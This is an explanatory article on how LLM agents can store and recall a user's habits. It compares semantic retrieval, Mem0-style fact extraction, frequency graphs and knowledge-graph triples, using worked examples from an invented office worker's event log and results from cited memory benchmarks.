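# How AI Agents Remember a User's Habits: Semantic Retrieval, Knowledge Graphs and Behaviour Clustering Compared

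## What is a habit to a language-model agent, and why does it need memory?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, after which its internal numbers, called weights, normally stay fixed. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser, a calendar or a code editor, so that it can carry out tasks in several steps. An agent that works for one person over months becomes more useful if it can take account of what that person usually does. To do that, it needs memory, which is a store of records about the past that the software around the model keeps and uses when it writes the next prompt (the text sent to the model). *DynamicMem* (2026), a test of long-term memory, treats this as what separates a personal assistant from a generic one.

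Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, write the behaviour of such an agent as π(a | s, h, p), the probability that it takes action a given the state s of the outside world (a request, the output of a tool), its own internal state h, and a representation p of the user's preferences. A memory system supplies p. Without p, the agent would treat two people the same way if they typed the same request in the same circumstances.

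### Why nothing carries over between sessions

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens. Each token is a chunk of text with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually one token, and rarer words are split into several. *Tokens*, a tutorial from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, splits the sentence "The tokenizer rocks." into five tokens, two of them for "tokenizer". Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for Claude.

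The context window is the text a model can use at once when it answers, including the answer itself. Its size is measured in tokens. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens, or roughly three and a half million characters, for recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2. It compares the window to a "working memory", separate from the text the model was trained on. Accuracy and recall degrade as the window fills, so a bigger window is not a complete solution.

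A session is one stretch of interaction. According to *Beyond Dialogue Time* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026), it may end when the user goes quiet for a while, confirms that the conversation is finished or opens a new thread. A session looks continuous to the user, but the software sends the model a separate request for every turn. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation each time because the interface is stateless by default. In its examples, a greeting uses 12 input tokens, and a request that repeats the greeting and its reply before adding a question uses 30. OpenAI also describes each request as "independent and stateless".

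Both companies can store a conversation on their own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it. The model must still receive the old text, and OpenAI bills the earlier tokens again as input when a developer chains responses this way. Anthropic's version, still in beta, expires five minutes after the last request, so it can't help an assistant resume work days later. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes the company as saying that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". For an agent to use anything from last month, a program must have stored it and must now put it back into the prompt.

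Putting a user's whole activity log back into the model's context window works for a while. For *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded the computer use of volunteers, mostly students, and collected 28,528 events in more than 500 hours, or up to 57 an hour. If each event takes 30 tokens to log, an eight-hour day at that rate adds nearly 14,000 tokens, and a million-token window is full after about 73 working days.

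### Facts, preferences and habits

"I am allergic to pollen" is a stated fact. The user says it once, and storing that sentence records the whole fact.

A preference is a liking for one option over another, such as short answers over long ones. Xu and colleagues separate explicit preferences, which the user states, from implicit ones, which the agent has to infer from behaviour. A habit is a pattern across many events, such as asking for help in about half of all spreadsheet sessions. No single event is enough to show it, and the user may never have described or even noticed it.

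Habits often reflect preferences, but not always. Someone may translate a document every Friday because a foreign office sends one, not because they enjoy translating. *HabitusMem* (2026), which describes a memory built from beliefs about the user, makes a similar point that shoppers form preferences through repeated choices, but a gift for a friend reveals little about the buyer's own taste. An agent can use the habit alone to predict when the user will welcome help, but to order wine for them, it also needs to know why they bought earlier bottles.

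Memory systems tend not to separate habits from preferences and single events. *Thinking Ahead* (2026) describes a store that sorts short statements into six categories. "Preference" covers both habits and likes, and "Activity" covers both recurring and past actions, so a weekly run and a single run last March could land in the same category. The benchmark (a standard test) in *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) has entry types for durable facts, the user's profile and single episodes, but none specifically for habits. The label probably matters less than what the entry holds. An agent that has stored only "Goes running", without a count and a date, cannot know whether to keep Tuesday evening free.

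Because habits repeat, a memory system also has to add up evidence across observations. In *Some Memories Must Fade*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) built 909 artificial user histories, each two to four years long, and sorted the facts in them by how long they stay valid. Stable facts, such as a profession, typically appear once and hold for between 90 days and ten years. Routine observations each hold for only 2 to 21 days but keep recurring with the same value. They were the largest class, at 42% of the total. A system that treats each routine observation as a separate fact will let it lapse or store the same thing over and over.

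The wording of an event also doesn't reveal which class it belongs to. In the same histories, content alone could account for at most 36% of the variation in how lasting a fact was, because an identical fact could be durable for one user and passing for another. A language model generated those histories, so the exact figure reflects their design. The same is plausibly true of real people, since "opened the spreadsheet on Thursday" reads the same whether the user does it every week or did it once by accident.

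### One worker's event log

Agents can find a user's habits in an event log, a time-stamped list of what the user did. *LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes such logs as more implicit, more longitudinal and closer to real use than the written self-descriptions used in many tests of personalisation. Its logs cover food, clothing, housing and travel, with about 950 records per user over twelve weeks. Tang and colleagues logged office-style computer use. Their software stored a screenshot, the time, the application's name and the window title, and began a new event whenever the user switched application. A model then labelled the events in which the user had turned to an AI assistant, which made up about a quarter of all events.

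A small invented log in the same style is easier to check by hand. One office worker has 60 past events. A typical entry might read: Tuesday 10:42, code editor, invoice_parser.py, asked for coding help. Sorted by application, the log looks like this:

| Application | Events | Ending in a request for help | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code editor | 20 | 12 | 9 coding, 3 explanation |
| Browser | 30 | 6 | 4 lookup, 2 translation (both on Friday afternoons) |
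| Spreadsheet | 10 | 5 | 5 data analysis |
| All | 60 | 23 | |

A habit in this log is a rate, the number of events with a certain outcome divided by the number in which it could have happened. The worker asks for help in 23 of 60 events overall, or 38%, but the rate is 60% in the code editor, 20% in the browser and 50% in the spreadsheet. The conditional probability of a request given the application is therefore more useful than the overall rate. The worker asks for coding help in particular in 9 of the 20 editor events, or 45%.

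Events without a request matter as much as the requests. Counting requests alone puts the browser (6) ahead of the spreadsheet (5), but dividing each count by the number of events for that program reverses the order, because the worker opened the browser three times as often. A memory that saved only the 23 requests and not the 37 events without one would have lost the habit.

The condition for a habit can be narrower than the application in use, as the translations show. They account for only 2 of the 30 browser events, about 7%, but their share of browser events on Friday afternoons would be 100% if the worker used the browser twice in those periods and 20% if ten times. The table doesn't include that count, so an agent would have to go back to the timestamps. Even then, two events are weak evidence of a habit.

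Ten events is also a small sample. The spreadsheet rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval (the range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well) from about 24% to 76%. That calculation assumes independent events, but real requests come in clumps. Tang and colleagues measured this clumping with a burstiness score, B = (σ − μ)/(σ + μ), where μ is the mean gap between interactions with an AI assistant and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. Purely random timing gives a score near 0. The volunteers scored 0.787, which means the standard deviation was more than eight times the mean. Twenty editor events from one bad week are therefore weaker evidence of a habit than twenty spread over a season.

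### Embeddings and graphs

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Anthropic introduces the idea with two hand-made scores, cuteness and size, on which "cat" gets 8.0 and 3.5. Real embeddings have far more dimensions, which the model learns during training and nobody labels. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* gives the default sizes of two text-embedding models as 1,536 and 3,072 numbers per text.

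The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. It multiplies two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both lists:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| × |b|), where |a| = √(a₁² + a₂²)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and higher means more similar. Take two invented scores, one for how much a text has to do with code and one for how much it has to do with figures. The worker is now debugging a script that adds up sales, which scores (4, 3). Three stored events are candidates:

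- Writing a formula for a sales sheet, at (3, 4), has a similarity of (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96.
- Renaming a function in a program, at (5, 0), has a similarity of 20/25 = 0.80.
- Adding up receipts, at (0, 5), has a similarity of 15/25 = 0.60.

The closest match comes from the spreadsheet, although the worker is in the code editor. Matching by meaning can return situations from other applications, which is sometimes what an agent needs and sometimes a distraction. The score of 0.96 measures how alike two situations are, but not how often the worker wanted help in them.

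A graph stores connections explicitly. Its nodes stand for things, and its edges stand for the relations between them. One habit needs only three nodes, which stand for the worker, the code editor and coding help. An edge labelled "opens" runs from the worker to the editor and carries the number 20. Another, labelled "ends in a request for", runs from the editor to coding help and carries the number 9. Dividing the second number by the first gives the 45%. A graph with named relations like these is called a knowledge graph. Many designs leave out the numbers. Su and colleagues, for example, store each fact as a subject, a relation, an object and a time, such as a visit to Tokyo on 23 May.

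### Inside the weights or outside the model

Developers can also train habits into the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on additional data and so changing its weights. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 741 examples from their real logs, its accuracy at judging when to offer help rose from 57.3% to 74.0%. Those examples came from a range of volunteers, so the gain may reflect what they had in common more than any one person's habits. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh gave a model a small set of extra weights in which memories of a single user strengthen with repetition and fade with time. On their artificial histories this scored 0.56, against 0.50 for a retrieval-based memory that used a similar amount of computation. The drawback is that developers can't directly add, correct or delete a habit stored in weights, as they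 can with an entry in an external store.

Semantic retrieval, user graphs and archetypes all keep the record outside the model and leave its weights unchanged. Semantic retrieval finds the stored events whose embeddings are closest to that of the present situation and adds them to the prompt. A user graph stores the applications, people and intentions in one user's life as nodes and the relations between them as edges, which in some designs also record frequencies. Clustering groups similar events and keeps a short description of each group, called an archetype. The full-history prompt puts the whole stored history into the context window, without a memory system.

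## How does semantic retrieval recall a user's past?

Semantic retrieval finds the few past events that most resemble the present situation and gives them to a language model. The model draws conclusions directly from those events, so the system doesn't have to work out the user's habits in advance. Engineers usually call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a term that also covers searching manuals or web pages in the same way.

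### From event to prompt

Tang and colleagues built a version for their office logs. It works in six steps:

1. Write each past event as a short text. A template joins the application, the window title and a label for what the user wanted, so the invented worker's Tuesday entry becomes something like "code editor, invoice_parser.py, coding help".
2. Turn each text into an embedding.
3. Store the embedding next to its text, with a separate store for each user.
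4. When a new situation arises, fill in the same template and embed that too. The agent is trying to predict what the user wants, so this field stays blank.
5. Compare the new embedding with the stored ones by cosine similarity and take the k closest. Tang and colleagues set k to 5.
6. Copy the five texts into the prompt, between the description of the current situation and the instructions.

As a formula, the retrieved set R is:

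R = the k events with the highest cos(q, vᵢ), among those with tᵢ < t

Here vᵢ is the embedding of event i, tᵢ is the time it happened, q is the embedding of the present situation and t is the present time. The condition tᵢ < t matters mainly in tests, because a live agent has no future events to look up. When a researcher replays an old log, the later events are already in it, and without the condition the agent could find the answer it is supposed to predict.

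Embedding the log takes a single pass. Each lookup then takes under 10 milliseconds, because an approximate index avoids comparing the query with every stored event. This is fast enough for an agent to search its memory every time the user switches windows. The model needs no extra training and uses the five events as examples of what this user did in similar circumstances. However, in Tang and colleagues' test, the events raised accuracy at judging when to help only from 53.7% to 55.0%.

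### Storing facts instead of events

Conversations are much wordier than event logs, so many memory systems for chat have a language model rewrite the history as extracted facts, which are short statements such as "is vegetarian", and search those instead. Research on agent memory often uses one such system, Mem0, as a comparison. Mem0 is a commercial system with an open-source version.

Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe the original design. After each exchange, a model reads the two new messages, a running summary of the conversation and the ten messages before them, and writes down any facts worth keeping. For each new fact, the system finds the ten stored facts with the closest embeddings and asks the model to choose one of four operations:

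- ADD stores the fact as a new entry.
- UPDATE adds the new information to an existing entry.
- DELETE removes an entry that the new fact contradicts.
- NOOP, short for "no operation", leaves the store as it is.

The main benefit of semantic retrieval is a shorter prompt. Chhikara and colleagues tested Mem0 on LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations with questions about them. The conversations average 26,000 tokens. Mem0 stored about 7,000 tokens for each conversation and put about 1,800 into the prompt for each question. It answered 95% of questions within 1.4 seconds. Putting the full history in the prompt took up to 17 seconds for the same share of questions, but produced correct answers more often.

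Extracted facts can also be easier to find than the passages they came from. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking How to Remember*, found that searching raw dialogue for "career" returned many sentences that only mentioned a job, while searching extracted facts led to the relevant evidence more often. But extraction lost 14.5% more of the wording needed for the correct answers than the original dialogue did.

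Summarising a conversation can remove the words that define a habit. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who says "Please use type hints everywhere", which a summary turns into "the user prefers type hints", losing "everywhere". A summary can just as easily drop "usually" or "only on Fridays".

To measure how much accuracy is lost by storing extracted facts instead of verbatim chunks of conversation, An changed only what the system stored and kept the search method, the answering model and the LLM judge (a language model that grades the answers) the same. Verbatim chunks led to correct answers on 43.9% of LoCoMo questions, against 28.0% for extracted facts. On LongMemEval-S, where each question comes with about 115,000 tokens of history, the scores were 67.4% and 45.4%. The size of the stored pieces contributed to the gap as well as the lost wording. In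 a control experiment, size explained 6.6 points of a 16.3-point gap.

Extraction did much better in an artificial test, where An planted each fact as one clean statement and asked questions that combined two or three facts. It answered 81% of the questions correctly, against about 25% for verbatim chunks. Habits seldom appear as single clean statements, so the first result is probably the better guide. Zhang and colleagues also found that raw records beat Mem0's facts on behaviour logs with all 19 models they tried.

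### Why extracted facts lose the count

Suppose the first of the worker's nine requests for coding help produces the fact "asks for coding help in the code editor". The other eight add nothing to it. A prompt printed in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) instructs the model to choose NOOP whenever a new fact is "redundant", so a system that follows it would discard all eight. The stored fact is true, but the agent can't tell whether it came from one request or nine. Editor sessions in which the worker didn't ask for help probably produce no fact, so the agent also can't calculate the share of sessions that included a request.

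Stored dates can also become wrong. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traced wrong answers back to the operation that caused them. Mem0 tended to keep high-level information about the user and drop the details, and some updates changed the time attached to a fact but not its content. An agent looking for a weekly routine would then work from the wrong days.

Mem0 has since changed its design so that it only adds memories. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwriting sometimes erased key information and that some deletions removed facts that would have been relevant later. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, both facts now stay in the store. Mem0's *Platform* guide warns developers that the number of memories will keep growing. The add-only design might also preserve repeated events, although the new pipeline still removes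 duplicates before storage.

Mem0 reports that its LoCoMo score rose from 71.4 to 92.5. The company changed its search method at the same time, so we can't attribute the whole gain to keeping old facts. Each query now retrieves about 7,000 tokens, roughly four times as many as in the 2025 paper.

Extraction is also slow. Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Memory Construction* that Mem0 took more than 20 minutes and 48 model calls to process 100,000 tokens of conversation. Their own system, Threader, keeps the original text and divides it by topic, which took 18 seconds and no calls to a large model. When they joined sessions into longer ones, Mem0 stored fewer facts and its answers got worse.

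### Recency and importance

Similarity takes no account of when an event happened or how much it mattered. *Generative Agents* (2023), which describes a simulated town whose inhabitants are controlled by a language model, added both to the ranking:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the present situation. Recency is 0.995 to the power of h, where h is the number of in-game hours since the agent last retrieved the memory. For importance, the language model rates each new memory from 1 ("purely mundane", such as brushing teeth) to 10 (such as a break-up). The software rescales all three scores to between 0 and 1 and weights them equally.

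At this rate, a memory's recency halves about every six days. After a month without being retrieved, it has less than 3% of its original recency. Each retrieval restores its full recency, so memories that are retrieved often tend to keep being retrieved.

This scoring suits characters in a story better than office habits, which consist largely of mundane events. A translation done on a Friday would probably get a low importance rating, and its recency score would have fallen to 0.43 by the following Friday, when the agent needs to recall it.

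*Generative Agents* also found that raw observations were a poor basis for generalising. When a user asked one character, Klaus, whom he would spend an hour with, he named the neighbour he met most often, though they only ever passed each other. The designers therefore had the model write "reflections" from time to time, general conclusions that cite the memories behind them. With these, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

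According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use the three-part score. Mem0 now uses a milder form of recency, which ranks recently used memories higher and idle ones lower without deleting them.

### Newer ways to search

Much recent work aims to improve the search itself. Embeddings are good at matching different wordings of the same idea, but they may place distinct names, such as "invoice_parser.py" and "invoice_printer.py", close together. Many systems therefore add keyword matching, which favours memories that share words with the query. Some also use a reranker, a second model that reads the query and each candidate together and reorders the candidates. *The Retriever Should Remember* (2026) uses a language model as the reranker and saves its scores for later searches. This improved answer accuracy by 2% to 7% over semantic retrieval alone.

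Cai and colleagues found that when Threader retrieved five segments of conversation per question, embeddings alone led to correct answers on 72.0% of LongMemEval questions, and adding keywords and a reranker raised this to 82.6%. With twelve segments, the scores were 87.0% and 90.6%. Retrieving more text can therefore provide much of the benefit of better search, up to a point. Beyond that, less relevant segments came in and accuracy fluctuated instead of rising steadily. Using a larger embedding model is also not a reliable fix, since *LMEB* (2026), a benchmark of embedding models on memory tasks, found that size alone did not predict how well they retrieved.

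Other designs let the language model direct the search. In *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026), the model first analyses the question, then chooses between matching by meaning, by keyword or by both, and writes a new query to suit. Some systems, such as Self-RAG, call the model several times for each question, which can be very slow. In Cai and colleagues' tests, Self-RAG averaged between six and seven calls and 94 seconds per question, while Threader searched without model calls, took less than nine seconds and was more accurate. Self-RAG's delay would be too long for an agent that has to decide whether to offer help as the user opens a window.

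### Five events out of twenty

Even a search that returns only relevant events may misstate a habit. The worker asked for help in 12 of 20 code editor events, a rate of 60%. Suppose the agent retrieves five of those events and, for simplicity, that they are a random draw. The probability that x of them show a request is

P(x) = C(12, x) × C(8, 5 − x) / C(20, 5)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. This gives:

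| Requests among the five | Rate the agent sees | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 20% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 40% | 23.8% |
| 3 | 60% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 80% | 25.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 5.1% |

The agent sees the true rate only about 40% of the time. About 30% of the time it sees two requests or fewer, so a worker who usually wants help looks like one who usually doesn't.

Using the five nearest events rather than a random five can help or hurt. If the worker mostly needs help with parsers, the five events most like the present one are a better guide than all twenty. But requests come in bursts, so all five might come from one bad morning. The label can also distort the choice, because it is part of each stored text but blank in the query. What the user wanted on a past occasion therefore affects how close that event appears.

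Retrieving more events reduces the sampling error, but a search can still miss some, and a single missed entry causes an undercount (*Beyond Static Dialogues*, 2026). *LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG* (2026) tested search over a personal chat history with 17 questions that required combining messages. The system failed on nine when it retrieved five passages, and retrieving 20 fixed only four of these failures. The questions had an average of 2.35 key passages each, so they weren't especially demanding.

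After retrieval, the model must count the events correctly. In *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested systems with questions about long records of agents' actions. A system that retrieved the original text answered 77.1% of questions correctly when they drew on one to five events, but only 10.0% when they drew on more than a hundred. The model also made counting errors in a separate test where it could see every event. It counted 14 events correctly every time, but got only 80% of the counts right when there were 53.

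Their solution was to have the model write down which events to count and have an ordinary program count them in a table with one row per event. On questions about the history of software projects, this raised the share of exactly correct answers from 35.2% to 49.0%. The largest remaining category of system error was choosing the wrong events to count. The same approach would give an office agent the 12 out of 20 exactly if the log labels every event correctly, but the agent would then be querying a database rather than searching by similarity.

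### Time, order and absence

Habits that depend on time are hard to find by similarity. Tang and colleagues' template has no field for the hour or the weekday, so the same web page produces the same query on Monday morning and Friday afternoon. The search has to pick out the worker's two Friday translations from 28 other browser events by their titles and labels. Adding the day to the text might help a little, but it would be one word among several. Filtering by timestamp would be more reliable, though the agent would first need a reason to suspect that Fridays are different.

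Mem0 gives the example of someone who has ordered pad thai from the same restaurant on eight Fridays in a row. A retrieval system stores each order as a separate record, so it can report what happened on 8 March, but a search for somewhere to book dinner may not return those records. Mem0 argues that such a system is no help in deciding where to book, which is a little unfair, since a capable model would surely notice the pattern if it saw all eight records.

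Semantic retrieval handles order poorly because each event has its own embedding. If the worker always opens the spreadsheet after an email from the accountant, neither event's text contains that connection. Mem0 reports that, with histories of 10 million tokens, its new version scored 90.4 on following preferences but 20.2 on putting events in order and 16.3 on reasoning about time. Mem0 says that retrieval gets harder at this length because similar content appears many times, and a routine produces the same kind of repetition in a log. *Beyond Static Dialogues* reports that models asked for the first book someone read after a certain event tended to name one that the history mentioned more often.

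Things a user never does are even harder to retrieve. A worker who never opens email before ten leaves no event for a search to return. Tang and colleagues' labels do cover events in which the user needed no help, so a search can return those. Exact counting doesn't necessarily solve the problem of missing events. The program that Yang and colleagues built treats an empty result as a sign that the model wrote a bad query, so it would not report a true zero.

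### Single events that the user can check

Semantic retrieval works best when the agent needs one particular event. If the worker asks when they last needed help with the invoice parser, the entry for Tuesday at 10:42 answers the question. *Learning Situation-Conditioned Thinking Policies for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026) describes continued access to the original evidence as the main advantage of retrieval-based memory, especially useful when a decision depends on a past event. The worker can also check the entry against their memory and, if it is wrong, delete it without affecting anything else in the store.

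A general statement such as "usually wants coding help" is much harder to check without a link to the events behind it. TriMem, a system by Sun and colleagues, links each extracted fact to the dialogue it came from. The agent searches the short facts and then reads the original words.

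## How does a graph store a user's habits and relations?

Engineers call two rather different kinds of memory a "knowledge graph". A frequency graph counts how often things happen together, such as how many of the worker's code editor events end in a request for help, so an agent can read the rate of a habit from it. A fact graph holds statements that a language model has taken from text, such as "Dana sends the sales sheet", and lets an agent connect statements that the user made weeks apart.

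Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Graph-based Agent Memory* that even the simplest memory stores count as graphs. A log is a chain of events, and a store of embeddings is a graph that connects every item to every other, with each connection weighted by similarity. A useful description of a graph memory therefore has to specify what the nodes and edges represent, and whether the software follows the edges when it looks something up.

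### Counting what happens in each application

Tang and colleagues built a frequency graph from the same office logs they used to test semantic retrieval, and it helped their agent more than retrieval did. It has four types of node: applications, keywords from window titles, intentions (16 kinds of help, such as coding or translation) and users. A program goes through the log once and calculates two rates for each application a:

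P(help | a) = events in a with a request for help / all events in a

P(c | a) = requests in a with intention c / all requests in a

For the invented worker's 60 events, the results are:

| Application | Chance of needing help | Share of each intention among the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Code editor | 12/20 = 0.60 | coding 9/12 = 0.75, explanation 3/12 = 0.25 |
| Browser | 6/30 = 0.20 | lookup 4/6 = 0.67, translation 2/6 = 0.33 |
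| Spreadsheet | 5/10 = 0.50 | data analysis 5/5 = 1.00 |

Multiplying the two editor rates, 0.60 × 0.75, gives the 45% of editor events that end in a request for coding help. Tang and colleagues keep the rates separate because their agent decides both whether to offer help and what kind to offer.

When the worker opens the editor, the software looks up the rates and adds them to the prompt as text. Tang and colleagues give the example "Based on historical patterns for this application: Code Programming 45%, Knowledge Q&A 30%". For this worker, the text might be "Help requested in 60% of past events in this application. Of those requests, coding 75%, explanation 25%." The model can still ignore these figures if the screen suggests that the worker's needs are different today.

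The agent sees the true rate of 60% on every lookup, whereas five randomly retrieved events would show it only about 40% of the time. A lookup takes less than a millisecond. Once the events have labels, building the graph needs no model calls, but wrong labels make the rates less accurate.

One application can hold several kinds of work, so the program also takes up to five informative words from each window title. For each keyword k it calculates

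P(c | k) = events with k in the title and intention c / all events with k in the title

and averages the results over the words in the current title. Suppose "invoice" appeared in eight titles, four of which led to coding help, and "parser" in four titles, three of which did. For invoice_parser.py the average is (0.50 + 0.75)/2, or about 0.63. A word seen four times has as much influence on this average as one seen four hundred times.

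The keyword rates also can't be compared directly with the application rates, because the denominator for keywords includes events without a request. With that denominator, the editor's rate for coding would be 0.45 instead of 0.75. A model given both figures in one prompt could easily underweight the keyword as evidence.

Other edges record transitions, or how often the user moves from one application to the next. These could show that the worker tends to go from the browser to the spreadsheet, an order that separate embeddings miss. However, Tang and colleagues list only the help rate and the two sets of intention rates as going into the prompt, so the transitions seem to go unused. Without them, each lookup reads only the numbers attached to one application or word, so an ordinary table of counts would do the same job.

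The published formulas also don't restrict the counts to one user, although the graph has user nodes and Tang and colleagues say they kept each person's history separate. An agent working for one person has to count only that person's events. Otherwise the 60% would describe code editor users in general.

### Two translations on Friday afternoons

The browser row of the table shows a weakness of frequency graphs. Translation makes up 33% of the worker's browser requests, but that figure comes from only two of six requests, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 70%. If a prompt contains only the percentage, the model cannot distinguish two requests out of six from 200 out of 600.

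Tang and colleagues try to reduce noise by dropping an intention unless its share exceeds 0.05 for an application or 0.1 for a keyword. Because the rule uses shares, not counts, a single request passes the application cut-off until that application has 20 requests. In a heavily used application, the same rule can remove a real habit. Forty translations among 1,000 browser requests would be good evidence of one, but their share is only 4%. Translation made up 92 of the 7,222 requests (1.3%) in Tang and colleagues' logs, so the rule would drop it from an application with the same mix of requests.

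The graph also has no node for the time or the weekday, so it can't record that both translations fell on a Friday afternoon. A designer could add a node for each half-day of the working week. The worker's 60 events would then spread over 30 combinations of application and half-day, an average of two each, and some combinations would look like habits by chance. Two translations placed at random among the ten half-days have a one in ten chance of falling on the same one.

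Statisticians often handle small counts by pulling them towards a broader rate:

adjusted rate = (x + m × p) / (n + m)

Here x is the number of times the outcome occurred in n events, p is the broader rate, and m is the weight given to p, measured in events. Suppose the worker used the browser on only two Friday afternoons and translated something both times. The raw rate is 100%. Across all browser events the rate is 2/30, or 0.067, so with m = 10 the adjusted rate is (2 + 0.67)/12, or 22%. If the worker's next ten browser events are all translations on Friday afternoons, the broader rate becomes 12/40 and the adjusted rate rises to 68%. Tang and colleagues' formulas include no such correction. Printing "2 of 6 requests" in the prompt would be even simpler, and the model could at least take the amount of evidence into account.

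### Turning text into triples

A fact graph usually starts from conversations or documents. A language model reads each passage and writes triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. It might turn "Dana in accounts sends me the sales sheet every Friday" into (Dana, works in, accounts) and (Dana, sends, sales sheet). It might add (invoice_parser.py, reads, sales sheet) from another conversation.

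Suppose the worker later asks whom to contact about a strange figure in the parser's output. The software can follow the graph from the file to the sales sheet, and then to Dana. Neither conversation contains the whole answer, and the one about Dana may not resemble the question closely enough for semantic retrieval to find it. Researchers call such questions multi-hop because answering them takes more than one step.

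Chhikara and colleagues built a graph variant of Mem0 that extracts triples in two stages. A model first lists the people, places and things in a message, each with a type. It then decides which pairs are related and names the relation, such as "lives_in" or "prefers". *G-Long* (2026) instead uses a small model trained on dialogue with matching triples, partly so that it names relations consistently. If a model writes "sends" one week and "emails" the next, the graph will contain two relations for one routine.

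Names also vary, so the software has to merge those that refer to the same thing. Mem0's graph variant compares the embedding of each new name with those of existing nodes and reuses a node if the similarity is above a threshold. If the threshold is too high, "Dana" and "Dana from accounts" stay separate nodes, with one person's edges split between them. If it is too low, the software may merge invoice_parser.py and invoice_printer.py into one node, and any path through that node can lead to a wrong answer.

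Merging can also erase the record of repetition, as fact extraction does. Nine requests for coding help may become a single edge from the worker to "coding help" unless the edge stores a count.

A triple has no obvious place for "every Friday". The model can put it in the relation, write another triple for it or leave it out. Splitting a sentence into triples may also separate details that belong together. One published prompt tells the model to divide "John position engineer in Google" into one triple for John's position and another for his employer. This works for one job, but someone who is an engineer at one company and an adviser at another would have two positions and two employers, with nothing to show which position belongs to which employer.

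### PersonalAI's three kinds of node

That prompt comes from Menschikov, Evseev and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalAI*, whose system limits the damage by storing the same text at three levels of detail:

- Object nodes stand for single things or concepts, and ordinary triples connect them.
- Thesis nodes hold complete statements, such as "North exit from kitchen is blocked by door".
- Episodic nodes hold the original passages.

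The system connects these levels with hyper-edges, which can join more than two nodes. One type links a thesis to all the objects it mentions, and the other links a passage to every object and thesis extracted from it. Hyper-edges also suit habits with several conditions better than ordinary edges do. Ordinary edges could connect translation with the browser, translation with Friday and the browser with Friday, even if no single event had combined all three. A hyper-edge would record that all three occurred together.

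To answer a question, a model picks out its key names and the software matches them to nodes. A search algorithm then collects triples from the surrounding part of the graph. The software ranks these by similarity to the question, keeps the best and passes them to the model, which writes an answer or reports that it has too little information. Menschikov and colleagues tested three search algorithms:

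- A* looks for short paths between the matched nodes, using embeddings to decide which direction to try first, and keeps the triples along them.
- WaterCircles spreads outwards from each matched node one step at a time and favours the triples where two circles meet. If the worker asked who in accounts knows about the parser, circles from "accounts" and "invoice_parser.py" would meet at the triple that connects Dana with the sales sheet.
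- Beam search extends several paths at once and keeps those most relevant to the question. In the tests it kept up to ten paths of at most five steps.

They also tried pairs of these algorithms and barred the search from one type of node at a time. The test questions came from three sets. DiaASQ consists of discussions about mobile phones on a Chinese forum, HotpotQA requires facts from more than one document, and TriviaQA asks general-knowledge questions. The best configurations, by the share of answers that an LLM judge accepted, were:

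| Test set | Best with a small model (7 to 8 billion weights) | Best with a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| DiaASQ | 0.22: Qwen2.5 7B, beam search, all nodes | 0.50: GPT-4o-mini, beam search and WaterCircles, no episodic nodes |
| HotpotQA | 0.47: Llama 3.1 8B, beam search, no object nodes | 0.77: GPT-4o-mini, beam search and WaterCircles, all nodes |
| TriviaQA | 0.66: Llama 3.1 8B, beam search and A*, no episodic nodes | 0.87: DeepSeek V3, beam search and WaterCircles, all nodes |

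Beam search, alone or paired with another method, was part of the best configuration for 12 of the 14 combinations of model and test set. The larger models always did best with beam search and WaterCircles together. But each configuration was tested on only 100 questions, so the margin of error is up to ten points either way. Choosing the best of 22 configurations on the same questions also inflates the winner's score.

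The model affected which nodes were useful. Among the small models, about 74% of the worst configurations excluded thesis nodes from the search. Among the larger models, 73% of the best configurations excluded thesis nodes, and only 7% excluded the original passages. Menschikov and colleagues conclude that small models need the short statements, while larger ones can handle long or noisy passages. If so, better models should have less need for a graph that rewrites what the user said.

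PersonalAI had no clear advantage over other methods. On TriviaQA, 62.0% of its answers exactly matched the reference answer, while the published scores of nine retrieval systems ranged from 53.9% to 79.8%. Menschikov and colleagues attribute the gap to those systems having been trained on the same data. On HotpotQA, PersonalAI scored 60.0%, while the best published score among nine other graph systems was 45.9%. But HippoRAG, another graph-based method, scored 60.2% when Menschikov and colleagues ran it themselves.

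Extraction often failed with some models. The software could not parse DeepSeek V3's output for 31% of passages, or GPT-4o-mini's for 10%, so those passages never entered the graph. DeepSeek V3's graph of DiaASQ contained only 2,270 of the 3,483 discussions. In a user graph, a gap of that size would make it impossible to tell whether the user never does something or the software failed to store it.

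Searching was also slow. A question took an average of 18 seconds with WaterCircles, more than three minutes with A* and six and a half minutes with beam search. Menschikov and colleagues later found a database that was six times faster, but even a sixfold improvement would leave beam search at about a minute, too slow to offer help in time.

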